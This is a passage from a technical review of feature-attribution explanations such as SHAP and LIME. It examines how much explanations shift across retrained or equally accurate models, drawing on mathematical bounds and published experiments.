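These weights add up to 1, so the gap changes by at most $2e$, and a gap above 0.04 is enough to preserve the order. The refused loan applicant had scores of (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), with gaps of 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05 between neighbours. A second network whose outputs stayed within 0.02 of the first network's would therefore rank all five features in the same order. Under the cruder rule, the fourth feature could still change places with the third or the fifth.

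The bound also shows how much two models must differ, given the difference between their explanations. In that example, retraining swapped the top two scores, changing the gap between them from 0.10 to −0.10. If both explanations are exact Shapley values, the two networks' outputs must have differed by at least 0.10 on some queried input.

### LIME is linear only with a fixed fit

LIME's coefficients come from a regression with a known solution. Let $y$ be the model's outputs on the altered copies, $Z$ a table of which features each copy contains, $W$ the weights of the copies and $\lambda$ a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are then

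$$\beta = (Z^\top W Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top W\, y.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is weighted least squares, and with a positive $\lambda$ it is weighted ridge regression. The model affects only $y$. If two models are explained using the same altered copies, weights and penalty, the same matrix multiplies both sets of outputs, so subtracting one explanation from the other again gives the explanation of the difference between the models' outputs.

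If the fit uses two features, all four possible copies, equal weights, an intercept and no penalty, the coefficient of $x_1$ is the average output with $x_1$ present minus the average output without it. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the coefficient is ½ − 0 = ½. Here too, changing each output by at most $e$ changes the coefficient by at most $2e$.

LIME has no such universal factor, because its matrix depends on the copies and their weights. Lin and colleagues found that LIME approaches occlusion when the kernel is very narrow and the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all feature sets equally, when it is very wide. The factor is 2 in both limits, and LIME's default settings tend towards one or the other. With too few copies, the factor can be much larger. The same is true of sampled KernelSHAP, whose regression can turn small differences in output into very large differences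 in scores.

Linearity fails when LIME first selects which features to report. If two features have coefficients of 0.30 and 0.29 and the user has asked for only one, a change of 0.01 in the outputs can reverse their order and drop the first feature's reported score from 0.30 to 0. Ribeiro and colleagues' original version limits the number of nonzero coefficients, so its scores can jump in this way.

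### Is the bound tight enough to use?

A Shapley value moves by the full $2e$ only if the first model's output is $e$ higher than the second's for every feature set that includes the feature, and $e$ lower for every set that leaves it out. Two features can't both meet that condition, so at most one score can move that far. In the two-number example, $e$ is 1 and the bound allows a shift of 2, but the scores moved by only ½. With ten features, a difference of 1 that occurs for a single set of five features moves each score by 1/1,260. If the differences all had size $e$ but random signs, a typical score would move by about $0.2e$. Differences between real networks are probably less random, because a network that depends more heavily on income will tend to differ from another whenever income is present.

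Lin and colleagues showed that the Euclidean distance between two explanations, taken over all scores together, is at most $2\sqrt{M}\,e$. With $M = 100$ features and $e = 0.02$, the limit is 0.4, which is large for scores that add up to at most 1. They described their bounds as conservative, and in many cases overly so.

The output's scale also matters, because two models can be nearly identical on one scale and far apart on another. Probabilities of 0.990 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but many analysts explain the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which are 4.60 and 6.91 and differ by 2.31.

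The bound is most useful when someone has changed a model slightly on purpose. Lin and colleagues mention quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, and distillation, which trains one model to copy another. If the copy closely matches the original on altered inputs as well as real ones, its explanations have to be similar to the original's. Without such a guarantee, an analyst would have to measure $e$ by running both models on the queried inputs, and could then calculate both explanations directly from those outputs.

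### Underspecification

Training doesn't make $e$ small, because it optimizes only a model's results on the training data. Accuracy is an even weaker constraint, because it doesn't measure how confident a model is, and two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can label as many as 20% of inputs differently.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data. They illustrated the idea with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data can be used to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. A transmission rate of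 0.4 with 5 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.25 with 20 days. Yet infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and about 48% in the second. The pair that a fitting program returns depends on where its search starts.

Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than simpler models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. But on average, two of the networks gave different labels to 16% of those photographs, and to 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to 2.4 percentage points.

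These percentages don't translate directly into $e$, because a label can flip when two probabilities are nearly tied. But $e$ is the largest difference on any queried input, and one explanation of a photograph may involve thousands of altered copies. Greyed-out patches damage a photograph much as pixelation does, so retrained networks probably disagree more on the altered copies than on the originals, though D'Amour and colleagues did not test masked images.

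D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The difference between the two ratings shows how strongly a model associates the profession with one sex. Across the models, the correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Model-agnostic explanations are also made by changing a word and observing the output, and here that method produced different results for models that scored almost equally on the usual test.

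Identical labels don't guarantee identical explanations either, because models can assign the same label with different probabilities. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found that models of different types can label a whole dataset identically and still get different attributions.

### Two features that are always equal

The simplest case of underspecification needs only two features. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income in pounds and again in pence, then rescales both features to have a mean of 0 and the same spread. The two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are then equal for every applicant. If model A outputs $x_1$ and model B outputs $x_2$, no test on real applicants could distinguish them.

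By default, KernelSHAP replaces absent features independently of those still present. Conditional SHAP instead draws replacements only from cases that match the features still present. For an applicant at $(1, 1)$, this means that if $x_1$ is still present, the replacement for $x_2$ must also be 1.

| Features kept | Model A, independent replacement | Model B, independent replacement | Either model, conditional replacement |
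|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |

With independent replacement, the two explanations have nothing in common. Both are correct, since each model uses only one of the features. The models agree on every real applicant but disagree on combinations such as $(1, 0)$, which no applicant could have.

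Accuracy also doesn't limit how far apart the explanations can be. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that under independent replacement, the score of feature $i$ in a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. A model that outputs $100x_1 - 99x_2$ also agrees with A and B on every real applicant, but its scores are 100 and −99 for an applicant one unit above the mean on both features.

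The random seed determines which of these models training produces. Suppose a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is trained to predict the value its two features share. Because the features are always equal, gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights at every step. The sum of the weights moves to 1, while their difference stays the same. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, and starting weights of −0.1 and 0.3 end at 0.3 and 0.7. The applicant's scores equal these weights, so the seed also determines which feature ranks first. A penalty on large weights would gradually remove the difference.

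Real data rarely contains exact duplicates, but near-duplicates are common. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and many genetic variants tend to be inherited together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different variant from every cluster of closely correlated variants. The models performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The formula above gives a score of zero to any variant a model leaves out, so explanations of two of these models could list largely different variants for the same patient.

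### What conditional replacement gives up

Conditional SHAP makes models A and B agree because it never queries them on impossible applicants. If two models have the same outputs on all realistic inputs, their conditional Shapley values are the same. Lin and colleagues call this strong implementation invariance. The weak form requires equal explanations only when two models have the same outputs on all inputs, realistic or not. They tested the strong form with two logistic regressions, with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1), on data where the first two features were identical. The conditional explanations were almost the same, while the explanations with independent replacement could differ widely. As the correlation between the two features fell, the conditional method's advantage shrank, because the models began to disagree on realistic inputs too.

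However, conditional SHAP can give a feature credit even if the model ignores it. In the table, $x_2$ gets half of the credit for model A's output, although changing $x_2$ alone would not change that output. Chen and colleagues showed the same effect using health records from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, conditional SHAP gave it credit and reduced the other features' share. With independent replacement, body mass index got zero credit.

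Whether that is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Chen and colleagues describe the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data, and they tested both purposes:

- **Loans.** They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on a peer-to-peer lending site, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the ranking from independent replacement. Conditional SHAP sent some applicants to features that the model barely used.
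- **Genes.** They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes, because it shared credit with genes that the lasso had dropped.

An elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, found the genes about as well with independent replacement as the conditional calculation did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds on a laptop, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

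Researchers still disagree about whether to use independent replacement or conditional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for almost all uses, because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because independent replacement tests a model on inputs that never occur and can give implausibly large scores to correlated features. An auditor who suspects a lender of discrimination may want both. Conditional SHAP can reveal that a model's inputs are proxies for a characteristic the lender has officially excluded, but it can't distinguish a model that uses the characteristic directly from one that uses a perfect proxy.

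Conditional SHAP is also hard to calculate because it requires estimating how the absent features are distributed given those present, for many different feature sets (*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, 2023). Lin and colleagues trained a separate neural network to estimate these distributions on a wine dataset with 11 features. For images they used fixed replacement values, as most practitioners do, because the alternatives require too much computation.

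If the estimate is imperfect, the explanations can still differ substantially. Suppose two classifiers' probabilities differ by at most 0.02 on realistic inputs, and for each feature set nine in ten altered copies are realistic. On the remaining tenth, the probabilities could differ by as much as 1. The average outputs could therefore differ by $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.118$, and a feature's score could differ between the classifiers by 0.236, compared with 0.04 if every copy were realistic. This is a variant of a bound by Lin and colleagues, slightly tighter because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

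Even a perfect estimate wouldn't give all accurate models the same explanation. The guarantee requires equal outputs on realistic inputs, but the 50 ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16% of real photographs.

### The range of importance across good models

If many models fit equally well, an analyst can report the range of importance a feature has across them. Fisher and colleagues did this for a feature's effect on a model's overall accuracy. They define model reliance as the model's expected loss after shuffling a feature among people, divided by its ordinary loss. A value of 1 means shuffling leaves the loss unchanged, and 2 means it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance within the Rashomon set.

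In the income example, suppose the target is the shared value plus noise with a variance of ½, and the features have a variance of 1. Models A and B then both have a squared error of ½. Shuffling $x_1$ raises A's error to 2½, so its reliance on $x_1$ is 5. B's error doesn't change, so its reliance is 1. Reliance on $x_1$ can therefore range at least from 1 to 5 among equally accurate models.

The range can still be informative on real data. Fisher and colleagues used records of 3,373 defendants in Florida to study models that predict COMPAS risk scores. The models were flexible regressions, not neural networks, and they kept only those with error at most about 10% above the reference model's.

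| Features shuffled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The two ranges don't overlap, so every good model in the class relied more on age and criminal record than on race and sex. This conclusion doesn't depend on which of these models the analyst trained. It is less certain for the whole population, because the 95% intervals overlap slightly.

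A range applies only to the class of models used to compute it. Here, a penalty on complexity capped reliance at 3.61 for every model in the class, accurate or not. Fisher and colleagues warned that COMPAS itself might therefore rely more on age and criminal record than the range suggests. In a simulation with linear models and a curved true relationship, their intervals contained the true reliance at least 95% of the time when the curvature was moderate, but not when it was strong. The intervals were also two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals.

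Fisher and colleagues also proposed a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among people who match on all the others. For the two income features, its value is 1 in both models, because neither feature adds information beyond the other. As with conditional SHAP, the practical drawback is that exact matches hardly ever occur when there are many features or continuous ones.

A separate range for each feature also hides how the features trade off. In the income example, a good model can ignore $x_1$ or $x_2$, but not both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps this information by recording each good model's reliance on all features together, as one point in a cloud. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures can be unstable even when the analyst computes them over a whole Rashomon set.

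Fisher and colleagues left calculating the range for neural networks as an open problem. Training a network repeatedly and comparing the results can only underestimate the range, because training may never reach the good models at the extremes. D'Amour and colleagues called their own retrained networks a conservative indicator for the same reason.

Counting the good models doesn't show how much their explanations differ either. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 small networks, using multilayer perceptrons for tabular data and 20-layer ResNets for images. They compared attributions from four methods, of which only occlusion is model-agnostic. Explanations did not necessarily agree less in pools with more near-optimal networks. Networks may respond to altered inputs in nearly the same way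 or quite differently, whatever the size of their Rashomon set.

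## Do explanations stay the same when a network is retrained?

Retraining the same architecture on the same data usually changes the explanations, even though it is the smallest change a developer can make when replacing a network. How much they change depends on the model, the data and how the change is measured. Nearly all the evidence comes from networks that are small by present standards, and some of the best-known figures come from explanation methods that are not model-agnostic.

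### Handwritten digits and chest X-rays

Watson and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and MIMIC-CXR, a set of hospital chest X-rays. They kept each architecture fixed and varied only incidental details of training, such as the random seed, the order of the training images and dropout. They explained every model's predictions on the same test images. For each pair of models, they measured separability, which is how accurately a logistic regression can tell the two models' attributions apart.

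The consistency score was about 0.33 for DenseNet-121, an image network with 121 layers and about eight million weights, and about 0.94 for support vector machines. These scores mean that the logistic regression identified the right model about 83% of the time for DenseNet-121 and about 53% of the time for support vector machines, which is barely better than guessing. In a poster on the same work, Watson reported high separability for every model shown and also tested three architectures with Integrated Gradients instead of SHAP.

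The support vector machines probably scored high because their training problem has a single lowest point, so every complete run on the same data should end at nearly the same model, whatever the seed or data order. A deep network's loss has many low points, and which one a run reaches depends on chance.

The figure for DenseNet-121 probably doesn't come from KernelSHAP, whose default settings would require more than 100,000 queries to explain one X-ray of the usual size pixel by pixel. Variants of SHAP that use the network's gradients need far fewer queries, but they don't apply to every kind of support vector machine, so the 0.33 and the 0.94 may also come from different explanation methods. The experiment is good evidence that retraining changes what a deep network responds to, but weaker evidence about LIME or KernelSHAP. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the highlighted regions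 moved, because separability can pick up differences too small for anyone to notice.

### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

Müller and colleagues (2023) tested KernelSHAP, LIME and three gradient methods. The starting weights were the only source of chance in training, so each network saw the same examples in the same order. They used the same networks as in their noise measurements: 20 classifiers of news items (the AG News dataset) and groups of small networks for the tabular datasets Dry Bean, Breast Cancer and Ionosphere.

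The networks in each group were about equally accurate and made almost the same predictions. Average accuracy ranged from 86% on Ionosphere to 95% on Breast Cancer, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point on every dataset. Müller and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones. The average distance between two networks was 0.03 on AG News, 0.02 on Dry Bean, 0.01 on Ionosphere and 0.002 on Breast Cancer. A distance of 0.03 is about the difference between giving a loan applicant a 90% and a 92% chance of repaying.

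An attribution explains a network's score for one particular class. If one network labels a news item "sport" and another labels it "business", their attributions should differ because they explain scores for different classes. Müller and colleagues therefore compared two networks only on inputs that both labeled the same way. This makes the test stricter, because any remaining difference is in how the networks reached the same label.

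The explanations still varied widely. Overlap between the top features was low for nearly every method and dataset. With KernelSHAP and LIME, the distance between two networks' explanations ranged from small to large on all four datasets, so a developer who retrains once could get explanations that are close to the old ones or far from them. Müller and colleagues warned that explanations would probably change drastically after a model update, and advised against reusing a stored explanation for a new model. However, they thought KernelSHAP and LIME had the best chance of keeping explanations "somewhat consistent".

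They did not say why these two methods might do better, but one possible reason is that a gradient measures the slope of the output at one point, and two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. Take $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of $f$ is always 1, while the slope of $g$ is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11. At some inputs, a gradient method would therefore show the feature counting for the prediction in one model and against it in the other. KernelSHAP and LIME compare outputs at points further apart, so a difference this small can change their scores only slightly, provided they use enough samples.

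The advantage is hard to quantify from this experiment. Gradients become very small when a network is confident, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities is nearly flat there. Two gradient explanations can then be close in Euclidean distance even if they rank the features differently, and the gradient methods showed small distances on the simpler tabular data. Müller and colleagues divided the KernelSHAP and LIME distances by the largest observed distance, so the scales are not comparable across methods. The KernelSHAP distances for the text classifiers also include the large sampling noise that remained at 300 samples.

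### Starting weights, data order and dropout

Apicella and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness that Müller and colleagues had held fixed. In each pool of 100 networks, they varied only the starting weights, only the data order, only the units that dropout switched off, or all three. They repeated this for five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes before each weight update), for a total of 8,000 networks.

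For tabular data, they used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. The datasets were ISOLET (recordings of spoken letters, 617 features), handwritten digits (64 features) and Waveform (21 features). For the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used 20-layer ResNets, which have fewer than 300,000 weights. They compared pairs of near-optimal networks on inputs that both labeled the same way, and measured how much their top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features overlapped.

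On the tabular data, explanations agreed less between networks with different starting weights than between networks that differed only in data order or dropout. When all three varied, agreement was generally about as low as when only the starting weights did. On the images, it mattered much less which of the three varied. Occlusion, the only model-agnostic method of the four, followed the same pattern as the two gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network.

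The weak effect on images fits Summers and Dinneen's earlier finding that starting weights, data order and other sources of chance each changed nearly the same share of a ResNet's labels. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar low-level features, such as edges, in every run, but they note that their experiment can't test this because all the tabular networks shared one architecture and all the image networks shared another.

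They also suggest, less convincingly, that accidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10 because the top 10% of a photograph is a long list of about 307 values. Two random rankings share on average 10% of their top 10%, whether the list contains 6 features or 307. A longer list only makes the overlap vary less from pair to pair.

The training settings may have contributed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 0.001 for the tabular networks and 0.1 for the ResNets. Small steps may leave a network closer to its starting weights, so differences in those weights survive training, as they did in the example of the duplicated income feature. The experiment also provides limited evidence about data order and dropout, because all 100 networks in those pools had the same starting weights. Different starting weights might have made the networks more or less sensitive to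 data order.

On the images, agreement between explanations hardly changed as Apicella and colleagues tightened the allowed gap in accuracy between the old and new networks from 3 percentage points to 0.1. So, at least for these images, a developer wouldn't avoid the problem by accepting a new network only if its accuracy is almost identical to the old one's.

### Text classifiers

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, had already trained text classifiers with ten random seeds each. The classifiers were small convolutional networks and networks that read text in both directions, with 128 units per direction. The texts ranged from film reviews and tweets to hospital notes averaging around 2,000 words. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was mostly between 0.2 and 2.7 percentage points.

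On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words or other units differed between seeds in a study that focused mainly on attention, a set of weights inside the network that outsiders cannot access. Madhyastha and Jain tested LIME on two of the datasets, news items averaging 36 words and film-review sentences averaging 19. They found a similar pattern of instability when they compared the top 20% of the words, about seven per news item and four per review sentence.

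They measured disagreement with Jaccard distance (1 minus Jaccard similarity), which makes it look larger than top-k overlap does. With lists as short as four words, replacing one word gives a distance of 40%. The LIME comparison also combines the effect of the seed with LIME's sampling noise.

### Hospital patients

Studies of models built for practical use report mixed results. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) used records from major Australian hospitals to predict whether an adult inpatient would deteriorate in the next eight hours and whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained each model five times, explained individual patients' predictions with SHAP, and checked whether each feature pushed the prediction in the same direction in every run.

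| Task | Top feature | Top five features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Readmission | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

A clinician who looks only at the leading reason would see almost no change in its direction after retraining. The direction was much less reliable for features further down the list. Agreement in direction over all features was 0.41, below the 0.5 that random signs would score if runs were compared in pairs. The measure may instead require all five runs to agree, in which case random signs would score only 1/16. Features that score zero in some runs could also lower the figure.

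The averages combine results from a neural network and XGBoost, a method that builds a sequence of decision trees, so they don't show how much the network alone varied. Brankovic and colleagues also don't say which SHAP variant produced them. On a clinician's advice, they did not use agreement on the exact order of the top features, because vital signs depend on one another. For example, low oxygen saturation and a high oxygen flow rate may both be signs of the same failing lungs, so swapping their ranks might not change what a doctor would do.

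### Credit and share prices

Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a Bank of England staff paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*. They trained networks to predict credit card defaults among 30,000 customers in Taiwan, varying the random seed, training time, learning rate, layer size and optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights). The most important feature was the most recent repayment status in 34% of the networks and the customer's sex in about 10%. Logistic regression coefficients were stable under different fitting procedures.

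The explanations came from Deep SHAP, which is not model-agnostic. A larger problem is that the networks were only slightly more accurate than a model that approved everyone. They were right about 78% to 80% of the time, and 77.9% of the customers did not default. Networks that have learned little beyond the average default rate have few reliable patterns to base predictions on, and their explanations may vary for that reason alone.

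Kumar and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of each setting. They gave every pair of networks a similarity score from 0 to 100, one for predictions and one for explanations, and used regression to estimate how much each difference in settings lowered the score. The results for a change of seed were:

| Networks | Fall in similarity of explanations | Fall in similarity of predictions |
|---|---|---|
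| Credit default | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| Share returns, LSTM | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Share returns, GRU | 8.0 | 1.2 |

LSTM and GRU networks, which are designed for sequential data, predicted the returns of 75 companies in London's FTSE 100 index. The figures in the table are for the period before the financial crisis of 2007–08. For shares, changing the seed lowered the similarity of explanations by more points than the similarity of predictions. The fall of 1.2 points in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For credit default, changing the seed lowered the similarity of predictions by more points.

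Comparisons between the two columns are uncertain, however, because each scale runs from 0 for the least similar pair in the experiment to 100 for the most similar. Even if all the predictions were nearly identical, the least similar pair would score 0, and a trivial difference would lower a score by many points. The same problem affects the paper's main comparison for credit default, in which predictions had a baseline similarity of 73.9 and explanations 52.8. These figures show that a change of seed affected the explanations, but not whether it affected them more than it affected the predictions.

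### Retraining on changed data

Developers usually retrain a network because they have new data. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied how much explanations should be expected to change in that case. Their theorem concerns gradient explanations and has two steps.

The first step limits how far the weights can move. Suppose training includes weight decay, a penalty $\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the size of the weights $\theta$. Let $d$ be the distance between the old and new datasets, found by pairing up their examples as closely as possible and adding the distances within the pairs. If a developer continues training the old network, with weights $\theta_1$, on the new data until it reaches new weights $\theta_2$, then

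$$\lVert\theta_2 - \theta_1\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C,$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the old network responds to changes in its input and $C$ is a small constant. Moving the data by $d$ raises the old network's loss by at most about $Ld$. Because of weight decay, the loss rises at least as fast as $\gamma r^2$ at a distance $r$ from its lowest point. The old weights must therefore lie within about $\sqrt{Ld/\gamma}$ of the new ones. Quadrupling the weight decay halves this distance.

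The second step turns movement of the weights into movement of the explanation. The average change in the gradient is at most $K\lVert\theta_2 - \theta_1\rVert$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the gradients are to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, Meyer and colleagues proved that

$$K \le \mathbb{E}\lVert\theta\rVert + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\,\phi(\theta).$$

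The averages are over the weights on the straight line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. The path norm $\phi$ combines the sizes of all the routes from an input to the output, and $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear rule each unit applies. Smaller weights and smoother activation functions therefore both lower the limit.

The first step also matters for KernelSHAP. If the weights hardly move, the network's outputs on altered inputs should hardly move either, and exact Shapley values can change by at most twice the largest change in output. But the theorem assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and is shaped like a parabola around it. It doesn't cover two networks whose starting and final weights both differ, which is the case Müller and colleagues tested. The bounds are also too loose to predict actual distances, and Meyer and colleagues intended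 them only as a guide to which training choices help.

They tested those choices on networks with five layers of 50 units. One dataset, from the World Health Organization (WHO), describes countries by 18 health and economic features, and the task is to predict whether life expectancy is above the global median. They trained one network on data from before 2012 and another on the full dataset, starting both from the same random weights. Raising the weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the distance between the two networks' weights from 3.50 to 1.79, and the distance between their gradients from 0.150 to 0.003.

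The benefit of weight decay is probably smaller than the fiftyfold fall in gradient distance suggests. Strong weight decay tends to flatten the network's response, which shrinks its gradients, and two very small gradients are close together even if they rank the features differently. Rankings also became steadier, but by less. On HELOC, a credit dataset, agreement on the top five features and their signs rose with weight decay, and it also rose for LIME and KernelSHAP.

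Smoother activation functions helped too. ReLU, the most common activation function, outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged, which creates a sharp corner at zero. Softplus rounds off that corner. When Meyer and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus on the WHO data, the gradient distance fell from 0.150 to 0.102, and to 0.076 with an even rounder version.

### How LIME and KernelSHAP fared

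Meyer and colleagues compared explanation methods on networks with ReLU and weight decay of 0.001. Their datasets included HELOC and Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, and they simulated a change in the data by adding a little random noise to every training example. Each retrained network again began from the same starting weights as the original. The table gives the share of the top three features that were in the top three for both networks with the same sign. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the input. The last column gives the agreement expected from random rankings and signs.

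| Dataset | Features | LIME | KernelSHAP | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 18 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| HELOC | 23 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult | 6 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

LIME and KernelSHAP explanations matched across retrained networks far more often than by chance, but on WHO and HELOC about one feature in three dropped out of the top three or changed sign. Few people would therefore have received the same reasons. On HELOC, all top three features and their signs matched in only 18% of the tested cases with LIME and 19% with KernelSHAP. For the top five, the figures were 7% and 9%. Some of this variation probably comes from sampling noise in the two methods, which plain gradients don't have.

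SmoothGrad's high scores seem to contradict the view that KernelSHAP and LIME offer the best chance of consistency. An important difference is that Müller and colleagues changed the starting weights and kept the data, whereas Meyer and colleagues kept the starting weights and changed the data. SmoothGrad's results also depend on how much noise the user adds. More noise averages the gradient over a wider region, which smooths out local variations in the function but makes the explanation less specific to the individual input. A model-agnostic method may become more consistent in the same way if it alters its inputs more drastically.

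Longer training made explanations less consistent. In a further test on HELOC, Meyer and colleagues checked the retrained networks after each epoch, or pass through the training data. The retrained networks' gradients were most similar to the original's after about 20 epochs, even when the original had trained for 60, and became less similar after that. Higher learning rates and smaller batches had a similar effect, probably because they give the networks more opportunity to diverge during training.

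### Models that stay in use while the data changes

Explanations can also change over time if nobody retrains the model. In 2026, Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral, in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, proposed an index for monitoring a stream of explanations. At each step it predicts a feature's typical SHAP score from the earlier scores, including any recent trend. If $r_t$ is the prediction error divided by the usual spread of the scores, the index over $T$ steps is

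$$1 - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{r_t^2}{\tau^2 + r_t^2}.$$

An error equal to the tolerance $\tau$ therefore contributes ½ to the average, and very large errors contribute almost 1. The index is 1 for a perfectly predictable stream.

Ostrowski and colleagues ran a test on simulated three-feature data that alternated between calm and disturbed periods. They trained XGBoost and a small neural network once, on the first six of 24 segments, and explained the models' predictions for the other 18. Both models continued to distinguish calm from disturbed periods almost perfectly. XGBoost's SHAP scores stayed steady in the calm periods but changed repeatedly in the disturbed ones, as the simulation moved between different kinds of disturbance.

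Because the models were fixed, these changes came from the data. A monitoring system that compares this month's average explanation with last month's would therefore raise alarms even if the model were unchanged. Isolating the effect of retraining requires explaining the same inputs with the old and new models. The index can also miss a gradual change. If a feature's score declines steadily from the highest to zero, each step is easy to predict, so the index may stay close to 1 even though the main reason for the decisions has disappeared.

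### Why the figures range from near 0 to above 0.9

The choice of measure alone can account for most of this range. On HELOC, Meyer and colleagues scored the same KernelSHAP explanations in three ways:

| What counts as agreement on the top three features | Score |
|---|---|
| Every top feature of either network has the same sign in the other | 0.91 |
| Share of features in both top threes with the same sign | 0.64 |
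| Both top threes contain the same features with the same signs | 0.19 |

A developer could truthfully report either that 91% of customers' main reasons kept their direction or that 81% of customers received a different set of reasons. Watson and colleagues calculate a consistency score from separability, which can be even lower because any systematic difference between two sets of attributions reduces the score. The score was about 0.05 for small networks trained on handwritten digits.

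The number of features also matters. With LIME, top-three agreement was 0.95 on Adult and 0.63 on HELOC, but Adult has only six features, so any two lists of three are likely to overlap. The amount of training data may matter too. According to Apicella and colleagues, Poiret and colleagues (2023) found that explanations of equally good models became more stable as the training set grew. Similarly, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining changed explanations most, relative to SHAP's own noise, on datasets of fewer than 1,000 people.

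Continuing to train an old network, rather than retraining from its original starting weights, kept the new weights closer to the old ones but did not clearly make the explanations more consistent. When Meyer and colleagues continued training on the updated WHO data, the weights moved by 1.53, compared with 3.50 when they retrained from the starting weights. The gradients moved by 0.122 and 0.150 respectively, a much smaller difference that was within the spread of the results.

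Retraining only the last layer can have a much stronger effect. Suppose a network computes features $h(x)$ in its earlier layers and multiplies them by final weights $w$. If a developer freezes the earlier layers and trains $w$ with the usual classification loss and weight decay, the training objective has a single minimum, as it does for a support vector machine. Two runs trained to convergence on the same data will then produce the same network whatever the random seed, so explanations computed exactly will also be the same. A study that retrains only the last layer of a pre-trained network will therefore find high consistency almost by construction, however large the frozen part is.

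## Do different architectures get the same explanations?

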